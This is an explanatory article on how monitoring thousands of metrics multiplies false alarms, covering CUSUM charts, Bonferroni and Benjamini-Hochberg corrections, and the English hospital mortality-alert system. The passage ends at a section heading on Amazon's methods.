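# Multiple-comparison false alarms when thousands of metrics are monitored at once

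## How small error rates on single metrics become many false pages

Running many statistical tests at once produces more false positives, which is called the multiple-comparisons problem. If each test has a 1% chance of a false positive, a thousand tests give about ten false positives even when there is nothing to find. Monitoring systems run tests of this kind all day. A company with thousands of servers records processor load, memory use, error counts and response times on each machine, and software compares every new reading with a limit, often once a minute. A reading outside the limit produces an alert, and some alerts are pages, which interrupt a person. If the limit on each metric gives one false alarm a year, 10,000 metrics give 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day.

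*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems, with a combined 200,000 alert rules, at one large internet company. More than 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Some alerts came from overlapping rules that engineers had written for the same fault, and a scheduled restart set off a burst every night. Others came from fixed limits that normal fluctuation kept crossing. An operator can delete the duplicate rules and silence the restart alerts, but normal fluctuation will still cause false alarms, and their number depends on how many metrics there are and where the limits are set.

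### One limit on 10,000 metrics

A stream is one metric of one unit, such as a server or a hospital, over time. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 streams and takes one reading a minute from each. Assume for now that nothing is wrong, that the readings on each stream follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that every reading is independent of every other. The operator sets alert limits three standard deviations above and below the average. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically stray from the average. A reading falls outside the limits with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 readings. Because nothing is wrong, each of these alerts is a false alarm.

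The same rule can also be stated in terms of p-values. A p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a reading at least as extreme as the one observed. A reading exactly three standard deviations from the average has a p-value of 0.0027, so alerting on every reading outside the limits is the same as alerting on every p-value below 0.0027. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) explains this equivalence for control charts, the graphs with limits that factories have used since the 1920s. Each alarm amounts to rejecting, at some level α, the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and α sets the false-alarm rate. Metrics that do not follow a bell curve can have p-values too. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains one method, which compares the new reading with *n* readings from a healthy period. The p-value is one more than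 the number of those readings at least as extreme as the new one, divided by *n* + 1.

Two formulas cover most of what follows. With *m* checks, each with false-alarm probability α,

expected number of false alarms = *m*α

In the running example, this gives 10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a minute, or about 38,900 a day, from a fully healthy fleet.

The other formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm. A single check stays quiet with probability 1 − α, and if the checks are independent, all *m* stay quiet with probability (1 − α) multiplied by itself *m* times. Hence

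chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)^*m*

*Beyond the one-way ANOVA for 'omics data* gives the textbook example of ten tests at α = 0.05, which have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. For 1,000 tests at α = 0.001, the chance is 63%. For the operator's 10,000 checks at 0.0027, it is so close to 100% that even one minute without a false alarm would be surprising.

The arithmetic is the same whether the checks come from many metrics or from one metric over a long time. In a column for the standards organisation ASTM, the statistician Bzik (2024) compares a single measurement taken every four minutes with 40 parameters measured on nine production batches a day. Both come to 360 checks daily, and with limits at three standard deviations, both give an average of nearly one false signal a day, as long as the 40 parameters are not strongly correlated. About 38% of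 days have no false signal, and about 7.5% have three or more.

### When metrics move together

Bzik's caveat about correlation matters because real metrics are rarely independent. Servers behind the same load balancer get busy at the same time, and a slow database increases the response times of every service that calls it.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on each other. It does change how much the number varies from minute to minute. Suppose the 10,000 metrics fall into 100 groups of 100, and the metrics in each group are so similar that they all cross their limits together or not at all. The operator still gets an average of 27 false alarms a minute, but about 76% of minutes now have none, and the rest have a hundred or more at once. The chance of at least one false alarm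 in a minute is therefore about 24%, not the practically 100% that the second formula gave. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) gives the general version of this result, in which positive correlation widens the distribution of the count without changing its mean.

Geneticists encountered this effect early because one experiment tests thousands of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, pointed out that the expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain, but that a variance formula assuming independence is inadequate. Klebanov and Yakovlev (2007), in *Diverse correlation structures in gene expression data*, repeatedly drew small samples from leukaemia patients' data, planted known differences in some genes, and counted the false positives among the rest. Over 3,000 repetitions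 the average was 6.2, below the nine that their procedure allowed, but the count in a single repetition ranged from 0 to 1,939. Differences between paired genes are close to independent, and when the researchers tested those instead, the range shrank to between 0 and 238. Anyone monitoring a fleet can take a similar step. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, suggest fitting a model of the shared pattern first and monitoring what is left over.

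Corrections for multiple testing do not stop false alarms from bunching together. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels on biological datasets so that no real differences remained, then applied a standard correction. More than 95% of the datasets gave no false findings, as the correction is designed to ensure. In the others, as many as 20% of all features were reported as findings, and in one type of data with especially strong correlations the figure reached about 85%. Kanduri and colleagues warn against the intuition that hundreds of findings cannot all be false. An on-call engineer could make the same mistake with 300 simultaneous alerts, which look like overwhelming evidence of an outage but are closer to one piece of evidence if the 300 metrics are near-copies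 of one another.

### Working backwards from a budget

An operator can instead choose a tolerable number of false pages and work out the limits from it. Suppose every alert is a page and the whole fleet may produce one false page a week. There are 10,000 × 1,440 × 7, or about 100 million, checks in a week, so by the first formula each may have a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 100 million. On a normal distribution, that puts the limits about 5.7 standard deviations from the average.

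Wider limits miss more real faults. Suppose a fault moves one reading by four standard deviations. With limits at three, the reading crosses unless random variation pulls it back by more than one standard deviation, so the operator catches the fault 84% of the time. With limits at 5.7, random variation has to push the reading out by another 1.7 standard deviations, which happens about 4% of the time. Widening the limits cuts false alarms from 38,900 a day to one a week, but the operator can then rarely detect a fault of this size from one reading.

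The figure of 5.7 also depends heavily on the readings following a bell curve. Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for data with more frequent extremes, has a similar shape in the middle. If the readings follow it, limits at three standard deviations give a false-alarm probability of about 0.012, roughly four times what the bell curve gives. At 5.7 standard deviations the probability is about 0.0007 instead of 1 in 100 million, and the fleet has roughly seven false pages a minute instead of one a week. Past data are a poor remedy because they require so many readings. With the counting method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a p-value of 1 in 100 million needs about 100 million healthy readings. One stream with a reading a minute takes 190 years to produce that many. The whole fleet produces them in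 a week, but pooling them makes sense only if healthy readings from different streams are interchangeable.

A limit of three standard deviations is not a mistake in itself. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, part of an online book on statistical process control (SPC), Walter Shewhart, who introduced the control chart in 1924, chose three as a practical compromise, based largely on the cost of searching for causes that do not exist. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare tells students that there is "nothing magic" about the number and that they should set limits from the false-alarm rate they can accept. Shewhart's compromise suits a person looking at one chart, but the cost of searching is different for an operator with 10,000 charts.

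### Average run length and accumulated evidence

Statisticians who design control charts usually measure false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of readings until the first false alarm when nothing changes. For a single chart with independent readings, it is 1/α, where α is the chance that any one reading triggers a false alarm. With alarm limits at three standard deviations, that is about 370 readings, or a little over six hours at one reading a minute.

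With many independent streams, the first false alarm comes sooner, roughly in proportion to the number of streams. It comes after about 37 readings on average with ten streams and after about four with 100. With 10,000, every round of checks produces false alarms, so the first comes at the first reading. Liu and colleagues define the false-alarm rate of a whole system as the reciprocal of its average run length, and note that this rate can be significant even when the rate on each stream is well controlled.

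Correlation between streams slows the decline, but its effect shrinks as run lengths grow. In *A Rule of Thumb*, Pollak (2021) proved that for two families of charts that accumulate evidence over time, the times to false alarm become nearly independent as the run lengths grow, even if the streams are correlated. He explains that a run of extreme readings on one stream usually comes with a run on its neighbour that is too weak to set off a second alarm. In his simulations of two charts with a correlation of 0.8, the first false alarm came after 1,007 readings on average, against about 850 under independence. At a correlation of 0.4, the gap was only about 3%. He also simulated 100 streams with a correlation of 0.5 and waited for ten to signal. The independence formula was off by 27% for a target run length of 741, and by under 5% for a target of 25,000. A large fleet needs long run lengths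 on every chart, so dividing a single chart's run length by the number of streams is a decent guide, except where streams are near-copies.

The older of Pollak's two families is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A limit on single readings ignores everything before the latest one. A CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, never lets it fall below zero, and signals when it crosses a threshold *b*. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, write the recursion as

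*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log[*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]), starting from *W*₀ = 0

Here *x*ₙ is the latest reading, *f*₀ is the probability density of readings when nothing has changed, and *f*₁ is the density after the change. A reading raises the total if it is more likely under *f*₁ than under *f*₀, and lowers it if it is less likely. For a rise of two standard deviations in a normally distributed stream, the logarithm is 2*x* − 2, where *x* is measured in standard deviations from the old average. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of e^*b* on the average run length for a threshold of *b*, so a threshold of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) ensures an average of at least 1,000 readings.

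| Minute | Reading *x* | Evidence, 2*x* − 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

The chart signals in minute 5, although no reading came near three standard deviations.

Accumulating evidence lets the fleet meet its false-page budget while detecting a lasting shift much sooner than a limit on single readings would. One false page a week across 10,000 streams requires an average run length of 10,000 weeks on each chart, about 190 years, which sets the threshold at 18.4. Halme and Koivunen also give an approximate lower bound on the average detection delay: the logarithm of the run length divided by a measure of how strongly each reading separates *f*₁ from *f*₀, which equals 2 in this example. The bound rises from about 3.5 readings at the old threshold to about nine at the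 new one. A limit at 5.7 standard deviations on single readings would take about a week on average to catch the same shift. The comparison favors the CUSUM a little, because here the operator knows the size of the shift in advance, and a fault that lasts a single minute leaves no evidence to accumulate.

### Error rates over a family of tests

A budget like "one false page a week" is one of several ways to count errors over many tests. Each way requires a family, which is the set of tests over which the operator counts errors.

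The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm across a family of tests. The usual way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed probability equally among the tests. To keep the chance of any false page in a week at 5%, the operator divides 0.05 by the week's 100 million checks, which gives limits of about 6.2 standard deviations. The correction holds under any correlation between tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. It is stricter than the earlier budget of one false page a week on average, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one in a given week if the checks are independent. Klebanov and Yakovlev call the expected number of false positives the per-family error rate, and they note that controlling it instead of the family-wise rate gives a test much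 more power to find real effects.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alerts, counted as zero when there are none. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort. If an FDR of 10% is acceptable, ten false alarms among 100 alerts are fine, but ten among 12 are too many. The best-known way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which ranks the p-values and sets a cutoff that loosens as more tests look abnormal. BH works on a fixed batch of tests, so continuous streams need other rules, some of which come from researchers at Amazon.

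Which rate is better depends on the situation. *Identifying the Complete Correlation Structure in Large-Scale High-Dimensional Data Sets* (2023) recommends family-wise control where a single false positive is very harmful and a missed discovery matters less. That would suit an alert that automatically shuts down a data centre, while the FDR suits a queue of tickets for the next working day. Halme and Koivunen observe that holding the average run length at a fixed level on every stream roughly controls the number of false alarms in a period, but not their share of all alerts. When nothing is wrong anywhere, the FDR equals the family-wise error rate, because every alert is then false.

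### How many alerts are real

An engineer with a page in hand wants to know whether it is real, and the false-alarm probability cannot settle that alone. Precision, the share of alerts actually raised that are true, also depends on the base rate, the share of streams in which something is really wrong. With base rate π, detection probability *d* and false-alarm probability α, a stream is faulty and raises an alert with probability π*d*, and healthy and raises one with probability (1 − π)α. The precision to expect is therefore

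π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)α]

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 streams have a fault that shifts the current reading by four standard deviations. With limits at three standard deviations, the operator gets about 8.4 true alerts and 27 false ones, a precision of 24%. If only one stream is faulty, precision drops to 3% with the same detector and limits. Raising the limits to 5.7 standard deviations makes almost every alert true, but the operator is then alerted to fewer than one of the ten faults on average.

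Tests on balanced data can hide how much the share of true signals depends on how many streams have shifted. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* reports 2,000 simulated charts, half of them with a real shift. The rules signalled on 885 of the 1,000 shifted charts and on 73 of the 1,000 stable ones, so a signal was about 12 times as likely on a shifted chart. The same source gives a rule of thumb that a ratio above ten is strong evidence. In the simulation, 92% of the signals were true. If one stream in 1,000 had shifted, about 1% of the signals from the same rules would be true.

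### Choosing the family

The calculations above treat all 10,000 metrics over a week as one family. The operator could instead set a limit on false alarms for each team or each day. The table shows how the choice of family affects detection of the same fault, a one-reading shift of four standard deviations.

| Budget | Checks in the family | Limits (standard deviations) | Chance of catching the fault |
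|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 | 84% |
| One false page a week for each team of 100 metrics | 1 million | 4.9 | 19% |
| One false page a day for the fleet | 14.4 million | 5.4 | 8% |
| One false page a week for the fleet | 100.8 million | 5.7 | 4% |
| 5% chance of any false page in a week, whole fleet | 100.8 million | 6.2 | 1% |

The setup in the second row is about five times as likely to catch the fault as the one in the fourth, even though the servers are identical. The difference is that 100 teams each accept one false page a week, so the company gets 100 a week. If a manager splits one of those teams in two and gives each new team the original team's full budget, the limits on their servers loosen again.

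No theorem determines which row to use. The choice depends on who answers the pages and how much a wasted hour or a missed fault matters to them, so a reasonable default is the set of alerts that one person or team has to handle. Bzik treats the choice as a matter of allocating resources and advises setting limits that give a manageable number of false signals without an unacceptable risk of failure. He remarks that statisticians "have not done your risk management homework". He also says that a limit should never be close to a known point of failure, a constraint that error rates don't include. For example, if a disk is 60% full on average, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, a limit three standard deviations above the average is 84%. A limit 5.7 standard deviations above the average is just under 106%, so the disk would fill up without ever setting off the alert.

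## English hospitals and 200,000 mortality charts

England's health regulator faced this problem in 2007, when it began monitoring deaths in acute hospitals across the country. The National Health Service (NHS) groups its hospitals into organisations called trusts. For each of about 160 trusts, the regulator kept a CUSUM chart for each of about 1,200 patient groups, defined by condition or treatment and by whether the patients were admitted as emergencies. These approximate figures multiply to 192,000 charts. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012), the main published account of the system, gives the total as "over 200000". The regulator was the Healthcare Commission until April 2009, when the Care Quality Commission (CQC) replaced it.

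### The Bristol and Shipman inquiries

Two scandals led to the system. In 1999 a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary commissioned statisticians at Imperial College London to examine the hospital's results. According to Imperial College London's *Improving the safety and quality of healthcare delivery using routine data*, they found excess deaths in open-heart operations on children under one. Part of the evidence came from Hospital Episode Statistics, a national database of hospital stays. The inquiry's final report said that the database had existed since the start of the 1990s but that nobody had recognised its value for analysing hospital performance.

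The other scandal was that of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. He was exposed by a badly forged will. The inquiry into his crimes asked the Imperial group whether statistics could have exposed him earlier. The group found that CUSUM charts of his patients' deaths would have signalled a problem sooner, even after allowing for the number of doctors being monitored.

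The group's pilot study also showed that many other doctors would have signalled. It adjusted only crudely for how ill or old each doctor's patients were, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the high death rates had innocent causes, such as caring for elderly people in care homes. In a comment published with their paper, the biostatistician Sheila Bird wrote that the investigations were costly and that innocent explanations had always been far more likely than a group of murderous doctors. If one doctor in 30,000 were a murderer, and a chart that was sure to catch him also signalled for 1% of the others, investigators would have to clear 300 innocent doctors for each guilty one.

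A stricter threshold would not have solved this. The doctors' patients really were dying at higher rates than expected, so more data would only have made the signals stronger. Dame Janet Smith, who chaired the inquiry, nevertheless recommended a national system for monitoring the death rates of family doctors' patients. In 2007, the Imperial group began sending monthly letters to hospital trusts with high death rates. The regulator also set up its own hospital alerts using similar methods.

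### From a count of deaths to a p-value

The regulator's calculation starts with two numbers for each group of patients in each period: the observed deaths *O* and the expected deaths *E*. The expected number comes from a model of how likely patients of that kind are to die. Spiegelhalter and colleagues turn the pair into a Z-score, which measures the gap in standard deviations:

*z* = 2(√*O* − √*E*)

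When four deaths are expected, 16 observed deaths score 4 and a single death scores −2. The more familiar formula (*O* − *E*)/√*E* gives 6 and −1.5, which exaggerates high counts, while a version with logarithms gives 2.77 and −2.77, which exaggerates low ones. The square root was a compromise that produced roughly symmetric scores on many kinds of data.

The statisticians then adjust each score for the trust's usual level and variability and enter it into a CUSUM. The regulator tuned its charts to detect a rise of two standard deviations, so each adjusted score *z* adds 2*z* − 2 to the running total, as in the five-minute example in the previous section.

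Correcting for multiple tests requires p-values, so a CUSUM total has to be converted into one first. Grigg and Spiegelhalter worked out how to do this in 2008. If a chart runs for a long time and nothing changes, its total is usually zero and occasionally climbs. The p-value of today's total is the share of time that such a chart would spend at that total or higher.

Earlier work had suggested default thresholds designed for a single chart, with a total of 3 triggering an "alert" and 5 an "alarm". According to the conversion, if scores are normally distributed, a healthy chart tuned to a shift of two standard deviations is above 3 about 1.5% of the time and above 5 about 0.2% of the time. Across 192,000 healthy charts, nearly 3,000 would be above 3 at any moment and about 400 above 5.

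### More variation than chance predicts

These p-values are correct only if chance accounts for all the variation between healthy trusts, which it rarely does. Statisticians call the excess variation overdispersion, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues give several causes. Risk adjustment may be poor, as it was in the Shipman pilot. Some indicators depend more on local policy than on luck. In large trusts, the numbers are so precise that differences of no practical importance become statistically significant. Some trusts may also provide worse care.

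In the third quarter of 2006, the Z-scores for deaths after emergency admission at 168 trusts had a standard deviation about twice what chance predicted. If a regulator ignored this and set limits at three of the predicted standard deviations, the limits would be only 1.5 actual standard deviations from the mean. An ordinary trust would then fall outside them with probability 13% instead of 0.27%. If all 168 trusts were ordinary, about 22 would raise a false alarm, while the regulator would expect fewer than one.

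Correcting for multiple tests hardly helps. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 168 trusts at 5%, the Bonferroni correction widens the limits to 3.6 standard deviations. But the actual standard deviation is twice the assumed one, so the limits are only 1.8 actual standard deviations out, and about 12 ordinary trusts still fall outside them. Bonferroni and BH both assume that an ordinary trust has a p-value below 0.001 only one time in 1,000. Overdispersion makes such p-values far more common, and the regulator can't find out how much more common by changing the cutoff.

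To correct for this, the statisticians estimate the real variation and widen the limits to match. In the multiplicative version, they average the squared Z-scores to get a factor φ, which would be about 1 under pure chance, and divide every score by √φ. In the additive version, they assume that each trust has its own underlying death rate and estimate the standard deviation τ of those rates. They then replace the standard error *s*, which reflects chance alone, with √(*s*² + τ²). In both versions, they first set the most extreme scores, for example the top and bottom 10%, to the nearest value in the remaining 80%, so that the worst trusts don't widen the limits used to flag them.

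Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive version, which has most effect on large trusts. In the 2006 data, τ was 0.05 on the square-root scale. At that value, unadjusted limits at three standard deviations give a false alarm on 0.7% of ordinary trusts with 25 expected deaths but on 18% of those with 400, because chance variation shrinks as expected deaths increase, while the differences between trusts do not. Mid Staffordshire, a trust later notorious for poor care, was inside the 99.8% limits after the multiplicative adjustment but outside them after the additive one.

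Widening the limits treats the present amount of variation between trusts as acceptable. If bad care causes part of that variation, the wider limits help to hide it. Bird complained that the regulator accepted overdispersion as a nuisance when it should have been trying to reduce it.

Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004) had already dealt with overdispersion and multiple testing together in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*. They monitored yearly deaths from all causes in 169 trusts in England and Wales between 1995 and 2000. They estimated the overdispersion from the data and adjusted for it with what was essentially the multiplicative method, and they used the false discovery rate to allow for testing many trusts over several years.

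With repeated readings, analysts can distinguish a trust whose rate is always high from one whose rate has got worse. Grigg, Spiegelhalter and Jones (2009) did this for MRSA bloodstream infections in NHS trusts. As Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe the method, it estimates a baseline for each trust from as few as two early readings, then pulls that estimate towards the national average because an estimate from so little data is unreliable. A "local" chart compares the trust with this baseline. A "relative" chart compares it with the national average and allows for the usual spread between trusts. A good trust that slips to average will show up only on the local chart, while a trust whose infection rate has always been far above average shows up on the relative chart.

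### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

After allowing for overdispersion in the p-values, the regulator still had to decide how small a p-value should trigger an alert. Spiegelhalter and colleagues chose to control the false discovery rate rather than the family-wise error rate. They expected many of the charts to reflect real problems, so trying to avoid every false alarm made little sense.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method, BH, in 1995. For *m* p-values and a chosen false discovery rate *q*, it has four steps:

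1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with the limit *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Raise an alert on that test and on every test with a smaller p-value, including any that missed its own limit.

The table applies this to ten invented p-values with *q* set at 10%. For comparison, it also shows a plain cutoff of 0.10 and a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.01, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 10%.

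| Rank *k* | p-value | BH limit | Estimated false share, 10*p*/*k* | No correction | BH | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.4% | alert | alert | alert |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 3% | alert | alert | alert |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 11% | alert | alert | – |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | 9% | alert | alert | – |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 14% | alert | – | – |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.06 | 15% | alert | – | – |
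| 7 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 34% | – | – | – |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 51% | – | – | – |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 70% | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 88% | – | – | – |

There are six alerts without a correction, four with BH, and two with Bonferroni. The fourth column shows why BH works. If all ten tests were healthy, a cutoff at *p* would flag 10*p* of them on average. Dividing 10*p* by the number of alerts at that cutoff gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false, and BH picks the highest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. The third p-value is above its own limit but still leads to an alert, because raising the cutoff to the fourth p-value lowers the estimate from 11% to 9%.

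The BH guarantee depends on how the tests are related. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that for independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most *q* times the share of healthy tests. If *q* is 10% and eight of ten tests are healthy, the limit is 8%.

Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the same bound holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher reading on any healthy test must never make high readings on the others less likely. Normally distributed readings with no negative correlations meet this condition when the tests detect only increases.

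For arbitrary dependence, they proved a weaker bound, which is the original multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. The sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 12.7 for 192,000. At *q* = 10%, the bound for the hospital charts could therefore exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. An operator can restore the guarantee by dividing *q* by the sum. In the table, that means running BH at 3.4%, which leaves the same two alerts as Bonferroni. For 192,000 charts, it means 0.8%.

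It isn't clear which case applies to hospitals. A hard winter raises deaths in many groups of patients at once, which is positive dependence. But if a clerk records a death under pneumonia instead of heart failure, one chart goes up and the other goes down. The worst case in the proof is contrived, and ordinary correlations seldom raise the average share of false findings that much. Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only the average, so it doesn't rule out the occasional large numbers of false findings that Kanduri and colleagues saw. Applying BH separately each quarter also limits the false share only within that quarter.

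### Why the regulator chose a fixed cutoff

The regulator's statisticians preferred BH-style control in principle but used a fixed cutoff instead. Spiegelhalter and colleagues explain that the BH-style cutoff changed with the data, which made it hard to justify to a general audience. They had also found that keeping false positives below 10% generally led to a cutoff near *p* = 0.001, so they fixed it there.

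The table shows why a moving cutoff can be awkward. Suppose each row is a hospital, and the fourth hospital's p-value rises from 0.037 to 0.05. BH now stops at the second row, so the third hospital no longer gets an alert, although nothing about its own patients has changed. A statistician can defend this because the evidence that a batch contains real problems comes from the whole batch, but a hospital manager who must explain an alert to the local newspaper will find that argument hard to make.

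A fixed cutoff is easier to explain, but it doesn't keep the false discovery rate constant. Under the BH formula, a cutoff of 0.001 corresponds to a false discovery rate of 10% when 1% of charts signal. If real problems became rarer and only 0.2% of charts signalled, up to half of the signals could be false at the same cutoff, whereas BH would have lowered the cutoff. The regulator's choice was therefore reasonable as long as the proportion of charts with real problems stayed near its past level, which somebody would have to check periodically.

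### Two hundred chance signals and thirty alerts

At a cutoff of 0.001, about 192 of 192,000 charts with no underlying problem should be above the limit at any time by chance. But Spiegelhalter and colleagues report only about 30 alerts a quarter, including both real and false ones.

Part of the gap may come from how signals are counted. The p-value of a CUSUM is the share of time a healthy chart spends above the limit, but a chart that stays there for two quarters needs only one alert. If each chart receives one reading a quarter, a healthy chart reaches this limit about once in 1,600 quarters, so about 120 new signals would arise by chance each quarter instead of 192.

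Grouping explains more. Many of the 1,200 patient groups are so small in a given trust that they have hardly any deaths, and the regulator combined some of them into baskets of related conditions, which left fewer charts to produce chance signals. But to reduce the expected false alerts from 120 to 30, grouping would have to remove three quarters of the charts, and even then chance alone would account for every alert. For only three of the 30 alerts to be false, in line with the 10% target, only about 4,800 charts could remain, or 30 per trust.

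Spiegelhalter and colleagues do not give the number of charts left after grouping, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap grouping closes. They also do not show how accurate the p-values were at such extreme levels, where a bell curve fits small counts poorly. The 10% figure is best read as the target used to set the cutoff, not a measured rate of false alarms.

### What the alerts led to

After an alert, analysts at the regulator first looked for innocent explanations, such as the way a hospital recorded its patients, and wrote to the trust only if none was convincing. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they pursued 42 with the trusts. The Care Quality Commission's *Regulator publishes closed mortality outlier alerts for the first time* (2009) stressed that an alert does not always indicate poor care. The regulator published only closed cases so that it would know the reasons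 for an alert before making it public.

In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts that the CQC handled led to an improvement plan at a hospital, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues call notable. Greg Phillpotts, another contributor to the discussion of their paper, replied that the percentage means little without knowing how often the method raises false alarms and how many problems it misses. A review prompted by a false alarm can still find something to improve, so 30% isn't an estimate of precision. Ian Hunt doubted that the charts could detect moderate or slowly developing failures with so many tests and such a strict cutoff.

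The system's best-known success was Mid Staffordshire. The trust's chart for stroke deaths stayed close to expectation until the summer of 2007 and then rose. On the CUSUMs that Spiegelhalter and colleagues later drew, the total passed 3 in July to September 2007 and 5 in January to March 2008. Stroke was one of several warnings. The regulator received 11 alerts about the trust, seven of them before it opened an investigation in March 2008. Imperial College London attributes four of those seven to its own group, though an undated Imperial project page puts the group's alerts at six in the first eight months of its system. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in patient coding. The investigation found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and a long list of organisational failures.

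Repeated alarms mattered as much in this case as any threshold. If healthy charts signal independently, a series of false alarms across different conditions in one trust is very unlikely. However, a trust-wide coding error could produce the same pattern, and the regulator had to investigate to rule that out.

### Later evaluations

The best evidence on the alerts concerns Imperial's parallel system, which covers 122 diagnoses and procedures. Its threshold allows each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months, a stricter standard than being above the limit 0.1% of the time. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) applied this rate to 135 trusts and 122 groups and calculated that chance would produce about 17 alerts a year, or 49 over the roughly three years they studied. The system raised 255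 alerts in that period, so about 19% could have been due to chance. The researchers note that the true share may be higher because the calculation ignores overdispersion by assuming that all trusts have the same underlying mortality. The same annual rate on the regulator's 192,000 charts would give 48 chance alerts a quarter, still more than the 30 it reported in total.

Cecil and colleagues also followed 172 alerts to see whether deaths fell afterwards. The risk of death, relative to expectation, rose by about 5% a month in the year before the alert and dropped by 61% over the nine months after it. It is hard to credit the alerts with this drop, because a hospital typically got its letter three months after its death rate had crossed the threshold, yet the drop was already 38% in a version of the analysis without any delay. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. But most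 charts picked out at their highest point will fall afterwards whatever anyone does, an effect called regression to the mean. The study had no control group that could separate these explanations.

A companion paper looked at what investigators found. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. Imperial sent 654 of them to trusts and withheld the rest, mainly because they involved very few deaths or repeated a recent alert. The researchers then went through the CQC's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, of which the CQC had pursued 154. They report these results for the pursued alerts:

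| Result of the trust's investigation | Alerts | Share of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 106 | 69% |
| Problems with the coding of patients' records | 77 | 50% |
| Failings that might have affected patients' outcomes | 38 | 25% |
| Action plan that the CQC accepted | 118 | 77% |

The 69% is weak evidence of good precision, because the trusts knew that an alert had gone off and were looking for faults, and nobody reviewed comparable records at hospitals without alerts. Cecil and colleagues cite earlier research that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled, so a careful search might turn up problems almost anywhere. Trusts also drew up action plans in 28 of the 48 cases in which they had not reported a problem with care. The 25% is closer to a measure of true alerts, though it depends on each trust's judgement of itself.

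Surprisingly, trusts with two or more alerts for the same condition within a year reported problems with care in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for single alerts. An unusual mix of patients explains repeated alerts better than chance does, because it recurs every year. Trusts more often blamed their patient mix, or reported that nothing needed improving, after repeated alerts. There were only 27 cases of repeated alerts, and the researchers call for more work before anyone relies on the difference.

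The CQC's other statistical tools drew sharper criticism. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* describes how researchers at King's College London checked the CQC's combined risk scores, which it used to choose inspections, against what the inspectors found. The predictions were wrong more often than right, and the CQC replaced the tool.

### The programme after 2020

The regulator's mortality programme has since ended. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital's neonatal unit, dates the CQC's programme from 2009 to 2020, excluding its two years under the Healthcare Commission. That evidence does not include a reason for the closure. The CQC has also included mortality figures in the dashboards its staff use to follow each service. Imperial's undated page lists its own alerts as running from 2007 "to present".

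National clinical audits, which collect detailed data on particular conditions, still report unusual hospitals to the CQC. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which commissions many of them, updated its rules for England and Wales in October 2025, according to HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance Table of changes* (2025). In July 2026 it published a template for notifying the CQC. HQIP's *What are outliers?* defines a persistent outlier as a trust that is in alarm on the same measure in both the latest four quarters and the four quarters before. Requiring a second year of evidence removes most alarms due to chance. It does much less about overdispersion, since a trust whose patients are sicker than the model assumes will probably be in alarm in both years.

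## Amazon's rules for false discoveries in endless time series

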